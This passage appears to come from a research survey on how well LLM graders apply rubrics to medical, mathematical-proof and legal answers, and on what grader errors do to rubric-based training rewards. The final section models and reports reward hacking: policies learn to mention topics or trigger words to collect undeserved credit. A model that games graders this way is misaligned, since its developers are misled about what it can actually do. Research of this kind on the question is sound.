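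Sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric about an antidepressant that gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose and took away 10 for recommending the same thing without first consulting a psychiatrist. Another criterion gave 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". The statement is true, so no answer can make it incorrectly. A grader that checks whether the statement is incorrect should mark the criterion as not met, while one that only matches the wording would give the credit that the author probably intended.

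A grade of "not met" doesn't always mean that an answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to write their own answers to 285 cases, and other physicians graded them. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. For the other 20, the physicians had more likely left out points that the rubric's author considered desirable than made mistakes.

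*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a standard for its grader using three senior physicians who did not help write the rubrics and could not see each other's verdicts or the grader's. It scores each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagree. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the margin of error around that macro-F1 includes the physicians' average.

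Matching a typical colleague's judgment is a reasonable goal for a grader on criteria about referral or hedging, where no better standard exists. That goal is too low for a drug dose, which the grader can check against a current guideline.

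## How well do graders check mathematical proofs?

One invalid step in a proof can undermine everything that depends on it, and the error is often hard to see from the wording. A failed proof can name the same theorems in the same order as a correct one, so a grader that looks for the expected content will find all of it.

People also agree more about errors in proofs than about errors in medical advice. Human judges who marked proofs as correct or incorrect for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) agreed about 90% of the time, well above the rate for physicians in HealthBench's grader test. Many competitions award each proof 0 to 7 points according to a marking scheme, a rubric that assigns points to steps.

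### A lemma without its hypothesis

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem that depends on a lemma, a smaller result that a proof uses to reach its conclusion. The task is to prove that a certain polynomial P with no repeated roots has at least one non-real root.

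The standard solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. After a reduction to the simplest case, the problem's assumptions imply that removing any one of P's *n* roots leaves a polynomial with a zero coefficient. There are only *n* − 2 positions where the zero can be, so for two of the roots it must be in the same position. Call these roots −*r* and −*s*, and let Q be the polynomial that remains when both are removed. If *b* is Q's coefficient at that position and *c* is the next lower one, then

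*rb* + *c* = 0 and *sb* + *c* = 0

Subtracting gives (*r* − *s*)*b* = 0. Since the roots differ, *b* must be 0, and then *c* is 0 too. So Q has two consecutive zero coefficients. This is a contradiction, because by the lemma a real polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots.

Now suppose a proof establishes the shared zero and then applies the lemma about consecutive zeros, citing Descartes' rule of signs (a theorem that limits the number of real roots). The lemma needs two zero coefficients in a row, but the proof has shown only one in each polynomial. One zero coefficient doesn't prevent all the roots from being real and distinct. For example, *x*² − 1 has no *x* term, and its roots are 1 and −1.

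| Item in the marking scheme | Points available | What the faulty proof does | Points deserved | Points from a grader that matches topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to the simplest case | 1 | Does so | 1 | 1 |
| Shows that two polynomials share a zero position | 2 | Does so | 2 | 2 |
| Deduces two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 | Says that the lemma about them applies | 0 | 2 |
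| Proves the lemma | 2 | Names the theorem behind it | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | | **3** | **7** |

The last item earns nothing because this scheme gives no credit for merely stating a theorem. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes for Ma and colleagues, and the experts who reviewed early drafts said the most significant issue to fix was that many awarded points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. A grader who applied such a scheme perfectly would still give the faulty proof undeserved points. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

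### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems, and had experts score them. They then tested graders that were given a correct reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points too high (+) or too low (−) five of the graders scored the proofs on average.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
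|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The marking scheme reduces over-scoring more than the reference solution does, and for DeepSeek-R1 the reference solution makes hardly any difference. Outside mathematics, reference answers helped graders a great deal. But a proof may use a different method from the reference solution, and the reference solution doesn't show how many points an incomplete proof should get.

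Graders do worse on weak proofs than these averages suggest. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 with neither document over-scored by 1.7 points on average. On strong proofs, which experts had given 5 to 7 points, it scored 0.8 points lower than the same model with both documents. So without the documents, it tended to give scores closer to the middle of the scale.

Missing knowledge is part of the cause. On problems that o3 could not solve well itself, it over-scored by 1.4 points when it had neither document. In one case it called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points, but with both documents it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, and 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error.

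*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found similar leniency in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study used solutions to 2025 olympiad problems from the website MathArena, and kept only about a seventh of those with zero points so that they would not dominate the sample. When the model graded in a single call with no reference, it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, and it tended to give credit for incomplete outlines. Only 32% of its scores were within one point of the human score, compared with 56% if every solution had been given the most common score.

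For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalizes a difference of three points nine times as heavily as a difference of one:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' scores) ÷ (the same average for randomly paired scores)

The values can be interpreted like ordinary kappa. The single-call grader reached 0.36 on its own, 0.42 with a reference solution, and 0.73 with both a reference solution and a rubric. To produce the rubric, the model picked the reference solutions most similar to the proof, broke them into main steps and divided seven points among the steps. Averaging repeated runs of the single-call grader did not consistently improve the results, so more computation alone does not explain the improvement.

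### Errors planted in correct proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in proofs to control the mistakes, instead of relying on those that models happen to make. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, contains 48 solutions adapted from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. For each one, they picked a target score and inserted errors that should lower the score to that target under the marking scheme. The planted errors include 27 logical gaps and 18 misapplied theorems, the kind of error in the polynomial example.

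Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions. Their scores differed by at most one point on 85% of the solutions, and their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76. The average squared difference between their scores was about 1.2, compared with about 5 expected from random pairing.

None of the 20 models reached 0.76. With the reference solution and the marking scheme, the best result was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without them, the best was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini. Both results were obtained after averaging 16 attempts. With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be partly chance. However, the comparison somewhat favors the models, because Ospanov and colleagues measured them against scores the experts had agreed on after discussion, which should be more reliable than one expert's first opinion.

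The next table shows six of the graders, using the most common score from 16 attempts.

| Grader | QWK with both documents | QWK with neither | Average error with both (points) | Average error with neither (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 0.52 | 0.40 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
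| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

Most graders in this test were too generous when they had both documents, and most were too strict when they had neither. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had found that graders were most generous when they had neither. The proofs may explain the difference, since many of those in the earlier study were failed attempts, while Trojan-Bench consists of good solutions that have been damaged. A grader that finds a real error in a good solution may mark the whole proof down heavily unless it has a marking scheme that shows which parts still deserve credit.

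For the last three graders in the table, the two documents lowered QWK. To find out why, Ospanov and colleagues examined the cases where the documents had changed a score most. In one of them, the experts gave a proof 0 points because it set up the problem incorrectly. The proof then applied Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in a group can be paired with something suitable, to this setup. GPT-5 mini gave the proof 0.75 points on average without the documents and 5.62 with them. It correctly gave no points for the setup but gave some for Hall's theorem, even though it noted that this step relied on the setup it had just rejected.

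The marking scheme split the grading of a proof into parts, and the grader scored each part almost separately. Ospanov and colleagues describe this as a weakness of small models, but Gemini 3 Pro did the same, giving an average of 5.25 points to a proof of this problem that deserved 0. This weakness could be worse in HealthBench's format, because each call gives the grader only one criterion and no information about which earlier steps have failed.

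Having the model grade a proof again rarely helps with this kind of error, since Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the solutions. Ospanov and colleagues instead had the model argue for every possible score from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument fitted the proof. This raised its QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its over-scoring from 1.38 points to 0.34.

Graders can show the same weakness when they have no detailed marking scheme. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests grading on university-level proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro recognized that a proof had established only part of what the problem required and still gave it half marks. It read the proof carefully and had the necessary knowledge, but it deducted too little for the flaw.

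### Grading too harshly

Ma and colleagues recommend a grader called ProofGrader, which gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme and takes the median of five scores. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers examined 50 solutions on which several of the five runs were far from the expert score.

Some solutions lost points for errors in abandoned attempts. Language models often start with a wrong approach, notice the mistake and begin again. On a 2023 Asia Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations before restarting and giving a valid argument. Human graders score the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the early errors, which can bring a correct proof's score close to zero.

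The grader also penalized trivial omissions and slips. In one solution to a USAMO 2023 problem, o3 used a valid approach but labeled a point incorrectly, and the grader treated all later claims about angles and lines as unproved. Elsewhere, the grader deducted points twice for a single mistake, once because later steps failed and again through a general deduction for a major error.

A stricter grader would make more of these mistakes. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models grade 28 students' answers to a university exam in discrete mathematics. Their first prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and with it the models sometimes gave too little credit for valid partial reasoning. A more lenient prompt reduced the average error per question for all six models, but it didn't always improve how they ranked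 students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with the human exam totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

Human graders need a rule about which steps a proof may skip. The instructions for *The Open Proof Corpus* allow small penalties for a missing step that follows without much work, but they require judges to reject a proof that calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that skipped one could not fill it in. The instructions also let proofs cite any theorem that is easy to find online and has a Wikipedia article. A grader that has not seen these rules could reasonably reach a different verdict on the same proof.

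### Pass or fail

Graders do better when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. A common test is IMO-GradingBench, a set of model-written proofs of olympiad problems with human scores from 0 to 7. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two similar sets and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

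The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In their explanations, the smaller models sometimes repeated a flawed step and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves and then accepted the proof as if it had contained that argument.

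Naik and colleagues then tested whether these models could find the errors at all. They used an AI agent to search for better prompts for GPT-OSS-120B and ended up with 12, each telling the model to check the proof in a different way. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the actual error. This suggests that it usually had the necessary mathematical knowledge but had not checked the right part of the proof. The figure is somewhat inflated because the agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs. The prompts were also too strict to use alone, as some rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

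One of the 12 prompts uses the grader's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then mark the proof incorrect if the repair was not trivial. A later method combined 12 calls and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. This improved the balanced accuracy of the open-weight models by up to 9.1 points.

Developers can choose which kind of error they prefer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that low-cost graders reached a kappa of 0.604 to 0.717 on IMO-GradingBench, and nearly the same kappa on proofs collected by Ma and colleagues. Ninety-four of those proofs had passed. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for this second set.

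| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of graders approve | 77 | 17 | 21 |
| All graders approve | 55 | 39 | 7 |

Requiring unanimity removes two thirds of the false positives but more than doubles the number of correct proofs rejected.

Almost-correct proofs are especially difficult to grade. *Hyperagents* (2026) examines an existing olympiad grader that sorts proofs into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The grader labeled 98 almost-correct proofs as correct and 27 as incorrect. A version that an AI system improved automatically still labeled 70 almost-correct proofs as correct.

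Even so, automatic grading seems accurate enough for comparing models by average score. In a manual audit for *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, reviewers accepted 45 of 50 automatic proof scores. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving olympiad problems, also found that automatic scores were highly consistent with those of experts who graded blind.

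### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without judging its wording. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in full detail in Lean's programming language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To apply the lemma about consecutive zeros, the author would have to prove that the polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row. The faulty proof contains no such argument, so Lean would reject it.

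Until recently, writing proofs in this form took so much work that it was practical only for selected results. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October Axiom Math, an AI company, followed with a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

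These projects aim to prove a theorem, whereas a grader has to judge a particular written proof. Someone has to translate an ordinary proof into Lean before Lean can check it, and a model that silently fills gaps when grading could do the same when translating. Lean would then accept the repaired version, which would establish that the theorem is true, but the original proof could still be wrong. If the translation fails, either the proof or the translator may be at fault. Lean also gives no partial credit, so it would reject the faulty polynomial proof without showing that it deserves 3 points.

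Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone accidentally included contradictory assumptions in the polynomial problem, Lean would accept a very short proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. Smaller mistakes can also change the meaning. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

A reader therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The classification is harder to check. Every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and all of these need definitions. If one definition is too broad, the formal theorem is weaker than the intended one. Still, the reader has to check only the statement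 and its definitions, not the 15,000 pages of argument.

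## How well do graders check legal answers?

No proof checker like Lean exists for legal arguments, because someone has to decide what a statute's words mean and whether they fit the facts. A correct legal claim must meet four conditions: the statute or court decision exists, it is in force in the right jurisdiction, it says what the answer claims, and the answer applies it properly to the facts. An answer can cite exactly what a rubric expects and still fail one of these conditions.

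A legal answer can rely on a rule that is no longer in force. Korea replaced its fire safety code with two new ones in 2022, and Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Case Law* that models such as GPT-4o often give the old standards. Checking what a rule says can also require reading a second rule. A Korean decree treats a floor as "windowless" if its openings total no more than one thirtieth of the floor area, but another decree defines how to measure that area.

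A sample task in *PRBench* shows how an answer can state a statute correctly but misapply it to the facts. A police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant. The man filmed the officer, who arrested him in his own driveway, and he is now charged with illegal wiretapping because the video has sound. Suppose an answer names the state's wiretapping statute and correctly says that both sides must consent to a recording, but only where the speaker can reasonably expect privacy. It then concludes that the officer could expect privacy because the driveway is private property. According to the rubric, that conclusion is wrong because an officer doing public duties where anyone can see and hear has no such expectation.

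The benchmark puts the two parts of this answer in different categories. "Legal Accuracy" means the answer identifies the right jurisdiction and states the law correctly, completely and consistently with sources a reader can verify. "Application of Law to the Facts" means it correctly works out what the law requires or permits in this case. The first three conditions therefore belong to accuracy and the last to application. The faulty answer would earn 22 points for three criteria about the content of the wiretapping law but fail the criteria about the officer in the driveway.

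Other criteria in the same rubric come closer to checking only for a mention. One deducts points if the answer "mentions State v. Gerring", so an answer that brings up the case only to explain why it is irrelevant would also lose points.

### How closely graders match lawyers

To choose a grader, *PRBench* had two experts and several models mark whether each criterion was "present or not" in answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.605 and 0.603, compared with 0.589). Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with them somewhat less (0.535). These figures combine law with finance and cover every kind of criterion, so they don't show whether graders agree with lawyers less often about how well an answer applies the law than about whether it is accurate.

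In a separate check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the benchmark's criteria as justified. Professionals seem to disagree less about what a rubric should require than about whether an answer meets those requirements.

In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which covers only law, three attorneys and three AI graders judged 341 criteria on 45 model-written answers. The graders' kappas with the attorneys' majority verdict ranged from 0.708 to 0.726, while the attorneys' kappa with one another was 0.644. *SoK* points out that these figures are not directly comparable, because a majority verdict is easier to match than a single colleague's. For GPT-5.4, the benchmark's current grader, 5.6% of all verdicts were false positives and 7.0% were false negatives.

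*SoK*, which covers work up to October 2026, lists 19 studies of automatic graders for open-ended legal answers. Some offer little validation. One compares its graders only with other graders, and another tests its grader on three exam scripts that had all passed. Few report how well the human graders agreed with each other.

The most consistent pattern in these studies is that graders do better with material written for the specific task. Without it, open-weight models gave German criminal-law exams marks that barely correlated with human marks. In a later study, adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law scripts and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law scripts, though there were only 16 of the latter. The scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders,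 so developers can't assume they will help every model.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) measures mention and correctness separately. It turns Korean court judgments into lists of legal issues, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, an insurer had to pay for a death only if an external accident caused it, so one issue was whether the cause was external or an existing medical condition. For each issue, the grader decides whether the answer covers it and whether the answer reaches the court's conclusion.

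Two groups of lawyers applied these rubrics to answers for 44 cases. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). GPT and Gemini models reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, and the small Gemma-3-4B only 0.20. In an error analysis, Gemini-2.0-Flash gave too much credit for both coverage and correctness because it accepted legal concepts similar to the right ones but not the same. It rarely rejected anything the lawyers had accepted. The grader didn't have to work out the court's conclusion, which was already in the rubric, but it still needed enough legal knowledge to tell similar concepts apart.

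### A failed exam with high marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it have to pass an exam. In the written part, candidates have two hours to decide a case and draft the judgment. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and must make no fundamental errors.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write judgments for the 2025 exam. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each marked them. The table shows the totals and three of the components, with the committee's points before each slash and GPT-4o's after.

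| Component | Points available | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o would have given each of them a high pass. GPT-4o also scored the best and worst judgments almost the same, though the committee had placed them 29 points apart. Their scores differed most on legal provisions. The committee gave no points for simply citing provisions, and noted that Bielik, a Polish open-weight model, had only repeated provisions from the case description.

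According to the answer key GPT-4o was given, the public buyer should have asked a bidder for a missing document under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's answer relied instead on Article 107(3), which the committee describes as a ban on adding documents. GPT-4o identified this error but called it a "minor discrepancy" and took off 2 of the 30 points. That deduction was far too small, as was GPT-5.2 Pro's when it gave half marks to a proof it had identified as incomplete.

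Other mistakes look more like missing knowledge or careless reading. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the judgment's provisions as "correctly referenced". The key listed only the provisions needed for the right solution, so GPT-4o would have had to know the statute to spot an invented article. But the key covered the size of the panel hearing the case. The committee faulted all three judgments for getting the panel wrong, and GPT-4o didn't list this error for any of them.

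The instructions may have made the grader more lenient. The criterion called for correct selection, interpretation and application of the law, but a later step instructed GPT-4o to assess whether the required provisions "were included in the document". A grader that followed this step literally would have checked only whether the provisions were mentioned.

The study is far too small to give an error rate, since it used one case, three judgments and one older grader. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because the researchers could not arrange blind marking. Its members said this had not influenced them, and even if it had, bias seems unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

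### When the grader is too strict

Chae and colleagues found the opposite problem. They collected 876 questions sent to Korea's National Fire Agency and the official replies. They gave GPT-4o each question, the official reply and a model's answer, and had it return 1 if the answer was correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the reply, or 0 if not. To test this grader, two of the researchers rated a set of GPT-4o's own answers.

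The grader passed a wrong answer in 0.9% of its verdicts and rejected a right one in 10.8%. The researchers judged 28% of the answers wrong, so the grader passed about 3% of the wrong answers (0.9 ÷ 28.0) and rejected 15% of the right ones (10.8 ÷ 72.0).

References usually make graders stricter, but the official replies can't by themselves explain why this grader was so strict. The grader in the Polish study was also GPT-4o and also had the correct answer, yet it was too lenient. Lee and colleagues' grader was also too lenient, even though it had the court's conclusions.

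Differences between the tasks probably explain more. The reference reply to a fire-safety question is only a few sentences long, and an answer that reaches the wrong conclusion openly contradicts it. A full judgment contains many findings, and a short answer key covers only some of the possible errors in them. The Korean grader also had to give one overall verdict and could reject an answer for any omission, because the prompt required completeness. In the Polish study, the grader could acknowledge a serious error and still award 28 points out of 30. No study has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

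Some of the Korean false negatives may not be errors. One person asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could do without fire detectors. The official reply was that an exemption for places with outside airflow might apply, and that the person should consult the local fire station. The model listed eight general exemptions, including that one and others for bathrooms and places with corrosive gas. The researchers accepted this answer, but the grader rejected it. A lawyer might well side with the grader, because the answer lists the exemptions without identifying which one fits the ramp. The raters were not legal specialists, although they had the official reply and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88).

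### Questions on which lawyers disagree

Lawyers can usually look up whether a statute exists and is in force, but what it means and how it applies are often open to argument. German examination law therefore bars examiners from marking a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can still get fewer points than a strongly argued one.

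A criterion such as "concludes that the contract is void" breaks this rule if a good lawyer could also conclude that it is valid. It also rewards guessing. *SoK*'s rule of crediting arguments and requirements instead of bare results avoids both problems. A criterion might ask whether the answer states the legal requirement, matches it to the facts and weighs the main objection. Naming the statute would not be enough, and a candidate who reached the less popular conclusion could still earn the points.

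Alternative solutions also cause trouble for yes-or-no verdicts. *SoK* recommends keeping four states apart:

- **Not met:** the answer should have done something and did not.
- **Not applicable:** the candidate's defensible solution never reaches the point.
- **Uncertain:** the grader cannot decide, and a human examiner should.
- **Check failed:** the grading system itself made an error, for instance by quoting a passage that is not in the answer, so the candidate should not lose points.

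Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is "yes". A candidate who defensibly answers "no" has no reason to discuss B. Marking B as "not met" limits this candidate to 4 points out of 10, while leaving B out of the total allows full marks, 4 out of 4, for a much shorter answer. *SoK* leaves it to the examiner to set a rule that makes the two paths comparable. If the "no" was wrong, B is missing because of that mistake, and the examiner has to decide how heavily to penalize it.

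Examiners can disagree about whether an answer has to name the decisive provision, even when candidates follow the same path. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable result without citing section 1023/1, which contains the good-faith exception that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point because the provision was missing. The others gave 7 and 8, and one of them considered the provision implicit in the reasoning. Three model graders gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7.

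A grader can therefore match the reviewers' average and still misjudge individual solutions. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the grader's scores differed from the blind reviewers' mean by only 0.01 points on average, while the reviewers' own scores for a solution were typically 23.9 points apart. The average difference would also be near zero if the grader scored some solutions far too high and others far too low. According to *SoK*, this grader disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

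It makes sense to test graders separately on settled and disputed points. A single correct label is reasonable for settled points, such as whether an article exists or a deadline has passed, and a false positive there is simply an error. *SoK* suggests accepting a set of defensible grades for a disputed interpretation instead of making the human graders agree on one.

Giving credit for arguments is also harder for the grader, which has to decide whether an unfamiliar argument is defensible or only sounds defensible. A reference solution is little help if it argues differently. *SoK* found no study that tested a legal grader on defensible alternatives written by candidates.

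## When does this gap make a rubric an unreliable training reward?

In training, the policy adapts to the grader's mistakes. If naming a topic earns points, answers that name it become more common, whether or not what they say about it is correct. The size of this effect depends on how often the grader gives credit for a mention alone and how often the policy can fulfill the criterion correctly.

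### What trying adds to mentioning

A short calculation makes the incentive clear. It is the author's own simplified model, not a published result. Suppose a criterion is worth 1 point and reads "gives the correct dose". The policy can say nothing about the dose, mention dosing in a general way, or try to state the right dose. Three probabilities determine what it earns:

- *t* is the chance that the grader credits correct content.
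- *f* is the chance that the grader credits a mere mention.
- *k* is the chance that the policy gets the content right when it tries.

A failed try, such as "inject 5 mg", counts as a mention. Silence earns nothing, and a mention earns *f* on average. A try earns *t* on average if it succeeds and *f* if it fails, so

reward for trying = *kt* + (1 − *k*)*f* = *f* + *k*(*t* − *f*)

If *t* is 0.95, *f* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.1, a mention earns 0.60 more than silence, and trying adds only another 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.035. The table also shows a stricter grader and a more capable policy, with *t* at 0.95 throughout.

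| Grader | Tries that succeed | A mention earns | A try earns | Trying adds | Undeserved share of the credit for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*f* = 0.6) | 10% | 0.60 | 0.635 | 0.035 | 85% |
| Lenient (*f* = 0.6) | 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Strict (*f* = 0.05) | 10% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 32% |
| Strict (*f* = 0.05) | 80% | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1% |

Training teaches correctness when trying to fulfill a criterion earns much more reward than just mentioning the topic. This requires a policy that often succeeds when it tries and a grader that seldom credits a mere mention. If the grader is lenient and the policy usually fails, training mostly teaches the policy to mention topics. Trying may also lose points, because a specific dose, unlike a vague remark about dosing, can violate another criterion. In the first case in the table, any such loss above 0.035 points makes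 mentioning the better choice.

Once every answer in a batch mentions the dose, the mention no longer distinguishes them, and correct answers should start to stand out if the batch contains any. If 10% of answers are correct, about 19% of batches of 16 will contain no correct answer. If only 1% are correct, about 85% of batches will contain none. In those batches, scores on this criterion differ only because the grader credits some wrong answers and not others.

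The result also depends on whether *t* is larger than *f*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a similar difference, between the rates at which a checker accepts right and wrong answers. In its mathematical model, wrong answers die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. The difference could be negative for a drug dose if the grader and the policy had both learned the same outdated figure. However, the model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. With a rubric, an answer that omits the required item and one that mentions it incorrectly both fail the criterion, but only the second earns points, so the reward can rise by 0.60 before the policy gets anything right.

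In this model, leaving out an uncertain claim always scores lower than guessing, because an omission earns nothing and a guess earns at least *f*. This would be true even with a perfect grader, since a guess that is right one time in ten still earns 0.1 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, where right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), penalizing mistakes changes this incentive.

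The penalty has to be large or reliably applied, though. Suppose a separate criterion subtracts 1 point whenever the grader detects a false claim. With the lenient grader and the weak policy, the grader would have to detect 71% of false claims before silence scored as well as guessing (0.635 ÷ 0.9). The strict grader would have to detect only 16%. A grader that credits 60% of wrong doses is unlikely to detect 71% of them under another criterion.

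### Errors that a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one mathematics experiment they describe, the reward was reversed on 40% of the questions, yet a 7-billion-parameter policy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

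Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment from the same review, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy ended with 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, probably because it could find correct solutions, which earned more reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which also plants triggers in a correct checker, reports that error rates at the start of training do not explain a run's outcome.

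When a grader gives credit for a mere mention, it makes an error that the policy can trigger, since the policy can bring up a topic in any answer. Unlike in the "python" case, no single phrase works on every rubric. The policy has to work out which topics a good answer would cover, and covering them often makes the answer better. A run with a lenient grader is therefore more likely to improve at first and then stall than to collapse.

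### Training runs with a weak and a strong grader

The four training runs in which Mahmoud and colleagues found six types of error can also be used to compare a weak grader with a strong one. In each run, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on either medical prompts or about 20,000 science prompts, and the grader was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). All other settings were the same. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training grader and the reference panel graded its answers.

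To find out what training was teaching at each stage, the researchers looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If an answer gains credit on criteria weighted 5, 4 and 1, and all three panel models reject the one weighted 4, the rate is 40%.

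| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

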